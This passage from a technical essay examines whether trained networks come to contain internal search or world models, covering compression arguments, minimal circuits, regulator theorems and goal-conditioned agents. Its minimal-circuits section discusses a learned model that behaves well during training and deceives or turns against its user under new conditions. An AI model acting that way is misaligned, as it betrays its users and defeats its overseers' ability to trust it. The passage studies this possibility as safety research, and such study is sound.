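Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made this argument in a passage on compression in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective that it represents explicitly. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer. Some tasks need very complex behavior, they reason, while training processes are generally biased toward simpler algorithms. A mesa-optimizer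 can produce complex behavior with a simple algorithm, because its parameters only have to encode how to search for good moves, not the moves themselves. It can also work out the important features of its environment as it runs, so training doesn't have to build them in.

Their example is a single long maze. A list of every turn on the route is long, while a program that solves any maze is fairly short, so a training process that selected short programs might produce a solver for all mazes after training on only one. Suppose the grid robot's searching program takes 8,000 bits and a list of moves takes 2 bits per move. The list is then longer for any route of more than 4,000 moves. But this comparison assumes that the robot can see the maze. If the program also has to store the map, at one bit per square, the map alone takes up most of the 8,000 bits that a list of 4,000 moves would.

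*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) rebuilds the argument around Wentworth's broader definition of search. He starts with a colleague whose jobs have included finding housing for 13 people on two days' notice, moderating online debates and building a prototype of an office. People manage goals like these without having practiced them. Wentworth argues that if training favors compact policies and covers widely varied problems, it will favor a few general pieces over many specialized ones.

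Wentworth adds that search is recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A search process that accepts any start and end can call itself on this smaller problem, so the same code solves both problems. He therefore expects search that accepts many goals, rather than search with a single goal built in.

Search also needs heuristics (rules of thumb) to be fast, and a new set of heuristics for every goal would use up the space that search saves. Wentworth gives two ways around this. A program can generate heuristics by a general method, such as ignoring some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests where to look first. A program can also reuse heuristics across goals, because they tend to depend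 more on the environment than on the goal. For example, it helps someone with a full calendar to find a free time slot first, whether they are planning a grocery trip, a meeting or a vacation.

### When search is shorter

Suppose that a policy must pursue k different goals in one environment. A search process, including its world model, takes 50,000 bits, and each goal takes 100 bits to describe. A policy without search uses a separate routine for each goal, at 2,000 bits per routine. The lengths are

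with search: 50,000 + 100k

with separate routines: 2,000k

With 26 goals, the searching policy takes 52,600 bits and the routines take 52,000. With 27 goals, the searching policy takes 52,700 bits and the routines take 54,000, so the searching policy is shorter from there on. With 1,000 goals, it takes 150,000 bits and the routines take 2 million.

But routines for the same environment usually have parts in common. Suppose that they share a library of 20,000 bits, with code for things like getting through doors, and that each routine then costs only 300 bits. Their total length is 20,000 + 300k, which equals the length of the searching policy at 150 goals, where both take 65,000 bits. Search is shorter only beyond that. In general, with S bits for search, L for the library, h for each routine and g for each goal, search is shorter when

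k > (S − L) / (h − g)

provided that h is greater than g. If each routine costs 110 bits, search doesn't pay until there are more than 3,000 goals. If each costs 100 bits, the same as a goal description, search never pays.

The compass rule is an example of this extreme. It takes the coordinates of any marked square and needs no extra code for a new one, so on open grids the searching program never becomes shorter than the rule, however many goals there are. The argument therefore needs both a variety of goals and tasks that no simple shared rule can handle. Hubinger and colleagues give tic-tac-toe as a task that simple rules solve perfectly. They expect search to be useful in chess and Go, which have enormous numbers of positions but a single high-level strategy that works in all of them.

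Wentworth's point that heuristics depend little on the goal also helps the case that short general policies need not search. Heuristics that serve many goals make search faster, but a policy without search could also use a library of them.

### Compressing a policy by its boundaries

Some policies are short because their actions change at only a few boundaries. Suppose a shop can hold up to 1,000 units of a product, and its best policy is to reorder whenever stock falls below a certain number. A table for this policy has 1,001 one-bit rows, but the threshold takes only about 10 bits.

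*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) develops this idea for optimal policies with a regular structure, such as those in which the best action changes in only one direction as stock rises. Decision boundaries divide the states into regions, each with its own best action. Pokou shows that, under these conditions, the boundaries are the smallest description from which an observer can reconstruct the policy. How hard the policy is to reconstruct depends on the shape of the boundaries rather than the number of states.

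With two products and between 0 and 99 units of each, a policy that reorders when stocks are low divides a 100 by 100 grid along a staircase-shaped boundary. There are about 9 × 10^58 such boundaries, so 196 bits are enough to specify one, compared with 10,000 bits for a table of the whole policy. A program that stores the boundary and checks which side of it the current stock is on performs optimally without searching.

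Pokou's theory starts from a policy that is already optimal, so a planner may have computed the boundaries beforehand, as with any amortized policy. It also covers only problems with regular structure. When the grid robot must handle every arrangement of walls, moving one wall can change the best move on many squares, and there is no obvious short list of boundaries. The shortest description of the boundaries may be a program that searches. The compression argument is most plausible for tasks like this.

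### Short programs can be slow

A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. This measure ignores running time, and Vendrov (2022) argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that this undermines the compression argument. His example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but sorting 20 items with it takes about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average, or 77 years at a billion shuffles per second.

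The simplest kind of search has the same problem. A brute-force planner for the grid robot can be very short, but to solve a winding corridor of 53 moves it may have to try 4^53 sequences of moves, or about 8 × 10^31.

A trained network has fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov gives the example of 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. That allows 5 billion operations in total, but even the 18-move trip across an open 10 by 10 grid has 69 billion possible move sequences. Training optimizes the parameters for the best results within these limits, and any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for anything else. Vendrov thinks the trained network may well be a loose collection of heuristics.

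Wentworth answers that efficient search is nothing like brute force, and that the tricks that make it efficient are general and take little space. On the trip across the open grid, breadth-first search extends almost all of the 100 squares. A version that gives priority to squares closer to the goal, measuring distance as if there were no walls, extends only 18, and the change takes one or two lines of code. The change helps much less in a winding corridor, where the route often leads away from the goal. This argument persuaded Vendrov, who became substantially more willing to expect this kind of search inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires. He had already made an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as random mazes.

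Part of the disagreement was about the word "search". Vendrov considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before choosing. He objected that Wentworth's definition seems to include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without trying any candidates. So even if the compression argument succeeds, it establishes only search in Wentworth's sense, and an experimenter who looks inside a network for rejected candidates may not find any.

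Vendrov also accepted the point about recursion, but only for networks that apply the same parameters repeatedly. Suppose one step of a search takes 1,000 parameters and the problem needs 53 steps. A looped network needs 1,000 parameters, while a network whose layers each have their own parameters needs 53,000. How many parameters search saves therefore depends on the architecture. A language model that writes out its reasoning reuses its parameters for every word, so this objection is weaker for such models than for a network that answers in one pass.

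### Minimal circuits

If short programs tend to search and fast ones don't, a penalty on running time might prevent internal optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favor internal optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavor them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had asked about the extreme case, whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be an internal optimizer that turns against its user under new conditions. A Boolean circuit consists of logic gates without loops, so each gate works once and the number of gates measures computation rather than code length. A program that repeats a 1,000-gate step a million times is short, but written out as a circuit it has a billion gates.

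Christiano suspected the answer was no. If a system behaves well only because it has worked out that good behavior currently serves its own goal, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and behave well.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that this hope fails if the tasks are varied enough. He considers a set of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". He assumes that the smallest circuit that does well on average trains a model on the data and then runs it, and that the model it finds for one of the tasks is deceptive. He then combines the tasks into one large task, in which the starting state determines which original task the circuit faces and no action leads from one to another. Doing well on the large task is the same as doing well on average across the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both, and it runs a deceptive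 model from some starting states. The size penalty applies to the training procedure but not to the models it finds.

Hubinger uses another break-even argument to compare a circuit that runs a training procedure with one that stores a good policy for every task. Storage grows with the number of tasks, while the training procedure stays the same size. If the training procedure takes a billion gates and each stored policy takes 100,000, the training procedure gives the smaller circuit beyond 10,000 tasks.

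One reader replied that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a direct solution, not because learning is the fastest one. The smallest circuit might consist of very good heuristics that nobody has discovered. Such heuristics would shorten a policy that doesn't search, as the shared library does in the break-even example.

Another reader pointed out that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. For any property, not only deception, it shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit with that property. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and explained that he included the details about search to make its assumptions plausible. The proof is therefore a good reason not to rely on a speed penalty for safety, but it is not independent evidence that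 small circuits search.

### Whether training favors short programs

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has about 8.6 billion bits of parameters, enough to store more than four million separate routines of 2,000 bits. Large networks can store long policies, so the compression argument works only if training favors short policies even when longer ones would fit.

Wentworth argues that training favors short policies because a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary. More parameter settings then produce that policy, so training is more likely to find one of them. Vendrov doubts this because he believes that training with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, finds policies with small parameters rather than short descriptions. He argues that if large networks contained short policies, engineers should be able to compress GPT-3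 into 10 to 100 times fewer parameters, but he knew of only about a twofold reduction before performance collapsed. Another reader, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that many parameter settings can produce the same policy even if engineers can't delete any individual parameter. He suspected that small parameters and short descriptions were roughly equivalent.

A theorem now supports a version of this. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped networks whose parameters are multiples of a fixed number δ. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the smallest parameters θ that compute f satisfy

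min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The norm ‖θ‖ₚᵖ adds up the sizes of the parameters, each raised to the power p. If every parameter is either zero or ±δ, the left side is just the number of nonzero parameters.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the nonzero parameters. Describing a network with N nonzero parameters requires specifying where each one is, which takes about log₂ N bits per parameter, or N log₂ N bits in total. Conversely, Musat shows how to store a program in the pattern of nonzero positions at nearly the same rate, and how a looped network can read and run it. A function whose shortest program takes a million bits therefore needs about 50,000 nonzero parameters.

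This only partly supports the compression argument. Musat's networks can loop for any number of steps, so the smallest one may run a program as slow as bogosort. The theorem is also about the best possible parameters, not the ones that gradient descent reaches. And because it is about very large K(f), it can't settle close cases like the break-even example, where the searching policy at 27 goals is only about 2.5% shorter than the routines.

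Musat also asked whether networks with random parameters tend to compute functions with short programs, which is closer to Wentworth's reason. If the parameters are drawn independently from the same distribution, then as the network grows, either almost no networks have small parameters overall or almost none ever produce any output. Musat calls this a partial negative result, because networks in the first case might still favor short programs, and notes that earlier work on networks without loops was more encouraging.

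In training experiments, networks tend to learn functions that are simple in several senses. In one toy task from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a network assigns one of four labels to each of four objects (a box and a circle, each in red or blue), so there are 256 possible mappings. The network tends to learn simpler mappings, such as one in which the first digit of the label gives the color and the second gives the shape. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that the functions networks are more likely to learn are also easier to compress. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), larger networks often learn simple functions too, even though they could represent more complicated ones.

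Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested directly whether networks behave like learners that look for the shortest description of their data. Such a learner minimizes

L(p) + N · loss(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits that it takes to describe model p, N is the number of training examples, and loss(p) is the average number of bits that it takes to correct the model's prediction for one example. Suppose that a simple model takes 1,000 bits and loses 0.5 bits per example, and a complex model takes 5,000 bits and loses 0.1. The simple model gives the shorter total up to 10,000 examples, and the complex one after that.

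The networks had to classify a handwritten digit as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's color gave an easy but unreliable clue, and in some versions a pattern at the edge of the image gave a more accurate one that required memorizing many patterns. Marty and colleagues calculated the amount of data at which the ideal learner would switch from one clue to another, then trained networks on different amounts of data and found where they switched. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

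This is good evidence that the networks trade complexity against accuracy. But Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by training the same kind of network on one clue at a time and adding up the extra errors it makes before it learns to use the clue. A model therefore counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples, not if it can be written as a short program. Breadth-first search takes a page of code, but we can't infer from this how many examples a network would need to learn it. If it needs many, the same preference for simplicity would favor heuristics. In these experiments, a shortage of data led networks to rely on color instead of shape. The study also doesn't test search, because digit recognition involves no planning.

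A function can be simple by one measure and complex by another. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) notes that measures based on description length are hard to compute for neural networks, and that finding a measure that is general, computable and usable in training remains challenging. The paper proposes measuring how high a degree a polynomial needs to approximate a network's behavior between inputs. A one-line program can check whether a string of 30 bits contains an odd number of ones, but no polynomial of degree less than 30 computes this exactly. Search may be similar, because adding a single wall to a maze can abruptly change the best move. A preference for smooth functions would then make a network less likely to learn search.

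The compression argument is a reason to look for search in real networks, especially looped networks with varied tasks and few shortcuts, but it doesn't justify assuming that search is there.

### What a proof would need

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair remarks that researchers use informal counting arguments to estimate how likely training is to produce internal optimizers, and that someone eventually has to make these arguments formal. To formalize the compression argument for a given class of environments and a required level of performance, someone has to exhibit a searching policy of at most B bits that performs well enough, and prove that every policy that meets the requirement without search takes more than B bits. Altair's cap on description length, set at B, would then rule out all the adequate policies that don't search.

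A programmer can write a policy that searches and measure its length. Nobody has proved the lower bound on the length of policies without search, partly because nobody has defined them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that there was no general and precise definition of an optimizer. A definition based on what the code looks like would not work, because a programmer can disguise any searching program. If the disguise needs a 500-bit decoder, for example, and the result counts as a policy without search, then the shortest policy without search is at most 500 bits longer than the shortest one with search, and the gap that the argument needs nearly vanishes. The definition has to count disguised search as search without also counting the compass rule.

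Counting programs doesn't show that short general policies must search either. There are fewer than 2^B programs shorter than B bits, so if a class of tasks requires more than 2^B different behaviors, some of them need programs of at least B bits. This limit is the same whether or not the programs search. For example, a policy that must store 1,000 unrelated goals of 100 bits each needs about 100,000 bits for them in either case.

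Even with a good definition, the proof would have to rule out every heuristic, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists know that most functions require enormous circuits, but they haven't proved that any specific problem with easily checked answers needs circuits that grow faster than in proportion to the input. The situation is worse with no limit on running time, because Gregory Chaitin proved that any fixed, consistent set of axioms can establish lower bounds on the Kolmogorov complexity of particular strings only up to some constant. With a time limit, a computer could in principle test every program shorter than 50,000 bits, but there are about 2^50,000 of them.

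Lower bounds on length are easier to prove for restricted kinds of policy. For example, the minimum length of a lookup table can be found by counting its rows. Similar results may be possible for policies that use a limited number of thresholds on grids with walls. These results would rule out particular alternatives to search, but a trained network isn't confined to any of these kinds of policy.

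## Selection theorems and the older results on regulators

The compression argument is about one kind of selection, in which training favors short policies. In 2021 Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* proposed a research program on selection in general. A selection theorem describes the kind of agent that a selection process favors in a broad class of environments. The process may be evolution, neural network training, or a market that bankrupts bad traders.

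*Understanding Selection Theorems*, a short introduction to the program, gives the example of an engineer who builds robots to mop floors. One prototype treats the current camera image as the state of the world, so if someone holds up a photograph of another room, it behaves as if it were in that room. A better prototype remembers the room it was cleaning and moves to get a clear view. If the engineer keeps the designs that clean best, later robots will tend to have this kind of memory. A selection theorem would prove a similar result for a class of environments.

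Wentworth wants to learn the "type signature" of an agent, a term from programming for the kinds of input and output a function has. Some of the questions are about goals, such as whether a utility function scores bets, states of the world or entire histories. Others are whether an agent has a world model at all, whether a probability distribution describes that model well, and which physical things the model's variables correspond to. The evidence can come from any system under selection. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he discusses how E. coli find sugar and in what sense financial markets are agents. He also suggests looking for a theorem that explains why organisms that stay in one place don't usually develop brains.

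A selection theorem can describe the best possible policies rather than the selection process, but researchers then have to assume that selection finds something close to those policies. One reviewer of *Selection Theorems* compared the research program to the theory of sorting, where any method that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs at least 62 comparisons to sort 20 items in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on. The reviewer also worried that theorems about agents would miss important systems that are powerful but don't fit the usual picture of an agent, such as language models trained only to predict text.

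Wentworth's examples of existing selection theorems include coherence theorems and a result from 1970 about regulators.

### The Good Regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe regulation with four variables. At an airport, D is a disturbance such as snow, S is the state of the system (the positions of the aircraft), R is what the control tower does, and Z is the outcome. S and R together determine the outcome, so Z = ψ(R, S). The best regulator is the one that makes the outcome vary least, as measured by its entropy:

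H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. The proof leaves out D and assumes that the regulator can respond to the exact state S.

Suppose the weather S is cold (−1), mild (0) or hot (1) with equal probability. A regulator can heat a room (R = 1), do nothing (R = 0) or cool it (R = −1), and the room's temperature is Z = S + R. One regulator does nothing on mild days, cools on hot days and tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat. The temperature is then 0 with probability 5/6 and −1 with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days, the temperature is always 0 and the entropy is 0. Alfred Harwood, who has worked on the agent structure problem with Altair, gives a three-state example with the same odds in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).

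The proof generalizes this step. If a regulator randomizes between two actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it can reduce the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It may still randomize between actions with the same outcome, such as switching on either of two identical heaters, but Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Their theorem is that the action of an optimal regulator without this complexity is a function of the state, R = h(S).

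The theorem requires only that R be a function of S, which is weaker than Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Wentworth, who repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), points out that a regulator that receives S and outputs S would count as a model. A three-row table that assigns heating to cold weather, no action to mild weather and cooling to hot weather also counts. If the room is so well insulated that the weather has no effect on it, a regulator that always does nothing is optimal. It is also a function of S, although its action reveals nothing about the weather. Harwood makes this point about constant regulators and concludes that the theorem is not really about models.

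Conant and Ashby saw part of the difficulty, noting that "model" has so many possible definitions that someone could make almost any claim true by adjusting them. Even so, cognitive scientists have cited the theorem as support for the importance of internal models. Thobani (2024) criticizes this use in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* because the definition also covers systems that have no internal model.

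### Limited memory and varied tasks

Wentworth first drops the assumption that the regulator can see the state. The regulator instead receives data X, which may be incomplete, and chooses R to maximize expected utility. If two values of X give the same probability distribution over states, P(S | X), the same action is best for both, and a regulator without unnecessary variation will choose it. Its action is therefore a function of P(S | X). Such a regulator behaves as if it calculated these probabilities, but it might be a lookup table from X to R.

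Wentworth was unsure whether the same holds for a regulator that minimizes entropy, because its choices after different observations affect each other. Suppose that after either of two equally likely observations, a regulator can bring about outcome a or outcome b with certainty. Either choice gives zero entropy after that observation, but if the regulator always chooses a after one observation and b after the other, the overall entropy is 1 bit. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2025) shows that the result still holds, even if the outcome is partly random. A regulator that randomizes between two actions mixes two overall outcome distributions, and the mixture's entropy is at least as high as the lower of their two entropies. If the distributions differ, always choosing the better action gives strictly lower entropy. The same argument covers a regulator that chooses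 different actions after observations that imply the same probabilities. Harwood states that all these theorems concern only the regulator's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure.

Wentworth gets a result about the regulator's internal structure by adding a memory. The regulator receives X and stores a summary M. Later it receives more data, Y, which determines its task, and it chooses an action using only M and Y. Suppose the grid robot's marked square is behind a left or a right door, with equal probability, and the robot gets three readings, each correct with probability 3/4. There are eight possible sequences of readings, but only the number of "left" readings matters. If that number is zero, one, two or three, the probability that the square is on the left is 1/28, 1/4, 3/4 or 27/28, respectively. If the robot's only task is to pick a door, it can store one bit, recording which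 door most of the readings indicated.

Now suppose the robot will later choose between taking a sure reward of c points and opening the left door, which gives 1 point if the square is there and 0 if not. It should open the door if the probability that the square is there is greater than c. If c can be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, any two of the four probabilities lead to different choices for at least one value of c. To play perfectly, the robot needs four memory states, one for each probability. A fifth would store information that never affects its choices.

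The general proof has the same two parts. If two values of X give the same P(S | X), the same strategy is best for both, so a memory that stores as little as possible doesn't distinguish them. If they give different probabilities, some Y calls for different actions, so the memory must distinguish them. M therefore corresponds one-to-one with P(S | X). The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator acts optimally.
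- Information arrives at different times, and the regulator has to carry some of it forward.
- The regulator stores as little information as possible.
- The later tasks are varied enough that any two different probability distributions call for different actions in at least one of them.

These conditions are strict. If the three values of c are equally likely, a robot that uses the same memory state for 3/4 and 27/28 loses points only when c is 0.9, and it loses less than 0.005 points per game on average. Training could easily miss an improvement that small, so the theorem doesn't show that nearly optimal systems store the full distribution.

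### The Internal Model Principle

One reader of Harwood's generalization objected that the theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, which regulates a room without modeling anything. A thermostat responds to the room's own temperature, so it acts only after an error has occurred. Conant and Ashby considered this a primitive kind of regulation and contrasted it with a cow's response to a stream of cold air. Nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold and make its body produce more heat before its blood cools. They also argued that control based on errors must always leave some variation in the outcome, but such a controller can eventually remove the error completely if the disturbance is predictable. Control theorists have studied what the controller must contain to do this.

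Suppose the output is y = u + 1, where u is the control signal and 1 is a constant disturbance, and the target is 0. A proportional controller with gain 9 sets u = −9y. Then y = −9y + 1, so the error stays at 0.1. With a gain of 99, it stays at 0.01. No gain removes the error, because if y were 0, the control signal would also be 0 and nothing would cancel the disturbance.

Another controller accumulates the error. It starts with u = 0 and at each step subtracts half of the current error from u. The errors are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, falling to about 0.001 after ten steps, while u approaches −1. In the limit the error it receives is zero, but it still has to cancel the disturbance, so its memory must hold the negative of the disturbance. If the disturbance changes to 3, u moves to −3.

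The accumulating controller, or integrator, works because its stored number stays constant when there is no error, just as the disturbance does. If the disturbance alternates between 1 and −1, the integrator settles into errors of 4/3, which is worse than doing nothing. The error goes to zero if the controller also reverses the sign of its stored number at every step:

u_next = −(u − 0.5y)

The controller's own rule of change has to match that of the disturbance.

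A controller with a fixed output of −1 would also cancel the constant disturbance, but it leaves an error as soon as the disturbance changes. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, therefore studied regulators that stay accurate under small changes in the system's parameters. For linear systems, in which effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes, they proved that such a regulator must use feedback from the quantity it controls, and that the feedback loop must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the outside signals. The copy can sometimes be in the controlled machine instead of the controller. *Tracking and Regulation*, a set of course notes, considers the simpler task of making an output follow a constant signal. If the machine already accumulates its input, as a tank accumulates water, the controller doesn't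 need its own integrator.

This result concerns structure because it constrains how the internal state changes, not just which action follows which input. The constraint is fairly loose, though, because a controller could store every past error and add them up again at each step. It would behave exactly like the integrator, but no single number in its memory would represent the disturbance.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, extends the result beyond linear systems, using only sets and functions. The main assumptions are that regulation is perfect, that the controller runs on its own whenever there is no error, and that its successive states reveal which state the outside world is in. Let α advance the whole system by one step and let γ read off the controller's state. Then there is a rule α_C for the controller alone such that

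α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x))

for every state x that the regulated system settles into. Reading the controller and advancing it gives the same result as advancing the whole system and then reading the controller. Each state of the outside world also corresponds to a different controller state.

The setting is so abstract that it includes systems that control nothing. Harwood, in *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, gives the example of two accurate clocks in different towns. Their states always match, so each counts as a model of the other, but if someone hits one with a hammer, the other keeps running. Harwood also retells Thobani's example of a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate every hour. The first wave either throws the rock far up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and later waves don't move it. The rock's position and how far its radioactivity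 has decayed together determine whether the current wave is high or low, so the rock counts as a model of the waves.

Harwood lists other differences from the agent structure problem. The model covers only the states in which regulation has already succeeded, but an agent must also represent bad situations to get out of them. The abstract principle does not allow for randomness, and real controllers usually keep receiving small errors. The integrator is a more convincing case than the clocks, because the disturbance changes its memory and its memory changes the output.

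### What the regulators contain

The four senses of "contains" separate these theorems:

| Theorem | Recoverable | Decodable | Causally used | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Regulator, including the version with incomplete data | Only if different states lead to different actions | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Good Regulator with limited memory and varied tasks | Yes, as precisely as the tasks allow | Yes, with the right code | Yes | Assumed |
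| Internal Model Principle, linear version | Yes, once the error is zero | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Internal Model Principle, abstract version | Not shown | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

In the version with limited memory, the robot's choice causally depends on which of its four memory states it is in. If an experimenter replaces the state for 1/4 with the state for 3/4, a robot that would have taken the sure 0.5 points opens the left door instead. But the theorem assumes the memory's narrow interface. The robot could consist of two lookup tables, one with 8 rows that turns readings into memory states and one with 12 rows that turns a memory state and a value of c into a choice. Such a robot would store the right probabilities without calculating them or searching for anything.

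None of the theorems shows that a regulator represents an objective or has a world model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. The robot's memory describes where the square probably is but not what opening a door does, and the integrator copies the disturbance but not the effect of its own control signal. Harwood suggests trying to combine the two approaches, because regulators in the Good Regulator theorems respond to a random environment without modeling how it changes, while those in the Internal Model Principle model the changes without responding to the environment.

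## Theorems that recover a world model from competent behavior

Unlike the regulator theorems, more recent results cover the effects of an agent's own actions. They assume a policy does well on many tasks and show how an observer can infer from the policy's choices how the environment responds to actions.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which predicts what happens when someone intervenes to change one variable. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. They point out that pursuing new goals takes strictly less knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. Suppose a water leak and an alarm always start in the same time step. An agent that pursues various goals in an unchanging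 building only needs to know that they occur together. If a tenant might disconnect the alarm, the agent also needs to know which one causes the other.

### A policy that accepts many goals

The 2025 theorem assumes the environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the exact state. A world model is any approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) with bounded error.

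A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its depth is the number of simple goals it contains. A composite goal is a set of sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot's composite goal could be to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

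The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that doesn't randomize. It has a failure rate δ if, for every composite goal ψ of depth at most n,

P(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · max over π′ of P(π′ achieves ψ)

If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.5, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. δ bounds the agent's regret, measured as a fraction of the best possible success rate. Unlike coherence theorems, this theorem does not assume the agent has consistent preferences, and it concerns the real environment rather than beliefs fitted to the agent's choices.

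### Reading a probability off a forced choice

Suppose the grid robot's floor is slippery, so trying to go east from square s takes it to the next square, s′, with a probability p that the observer doesn't know. The observer gives the robot a composite goal that it can meet in two ways. It can first move north, then try to go east from s ten times and reach s′ at most k times. Or it can first move south, then make the ten tries and reach s′ more than k times.

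The opening move only commits the robot to one side of a bet. It doesn't affect the tries, because the robot can always get back to s. The robot can't influence how many tries succeed, so its best chance of winning depends only on p and k. If p is 0.7, the probability of at most six successes is 0.35 and the probability of at most seven is 0.62, so the best policy bets on "more than k" for every k up to 6 and on "at most k" from 7 onward. An observer who goes through the values of k and sees the switch at 7 estimates that p is 7/10.

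A less competent policy may switch at a different value. With δ = 0.5, it can take the worse side of a bet only if that side wins at least half as often as the better one. In this example it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer's estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives an estimate of the whole transition function.

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

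|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try uses up two simple goals, one for going east from s and one for where the robot lands, and the opening move uses one more. A depth of n = 101 therefore allows 50 tries. At that depth the bounds are:

| True probability P | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.424 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 0.0063 | 0.045 |

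The bound for δ = 0.99 and P = 0.5 is useless at this depth, but it falls to 0.1 at a depth of 5,001. With thousands of tries, the wrong side of most bets almost never wins, so a policy that chose it would fail to do even 1% as well as the best one. For any δ below 1, deep enough goals give the observer an estimate as accurate as desired.

In the bottom row of the table, where the policy is perfect and P = 0.001, the error can be more than four times as large as P. In 50 tries, the robot will most likely never reach s′, so the best policy always bets on "at most k", and the observer estimates that P is zero. These bets can't distinguish 0.001 from zero with fewer than 693 tries, which requires a depth of 1,387. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with a short horizon, only needs a fairly sparse model that covers the more common transitions. This limits what a safety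 engineer could learn from the method, because the engineer would want the model to include rare failures, such as a floor that gives way once in a thousand steps.

### Short-sighted agents and an experiment

At n = 1 the bound divides by zero, so Richens and colleagues separately examined agents that only have to reach their goals in the next step. They proved that an observer can't bound any transition probability from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal. If every action in a state has the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of P between 0 and 1.

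The policy still reveals how the moves' chances of success compare. If the robot goes east to reach a given square, east must be at least as likely to get it there as north. The observer who mapped the open grid from 360 first moves had to assume that one of the four moves was certain to succeed.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agent took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, estimated the transition probabilities from them, and planned with the estimates. The procedure used only the agent's choices. With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at a goal depth of 10 to 0.031 at 200, and was still 0.031 at 600. With 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155.

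The remaining error probably came from the agent's own estimates. Ten thousand steps provide about 100 observations for each combination of state and action, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average. In another version of the theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent performs well by the standards of its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

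All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked. This is encouraging because real agents will also fail on some goals. However, these agents were designed with a world model, so the experiment shows only that an observer can extract an existing model. It doesn't show that agents designed without a world model learn one during training.

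### Weaker assumptions

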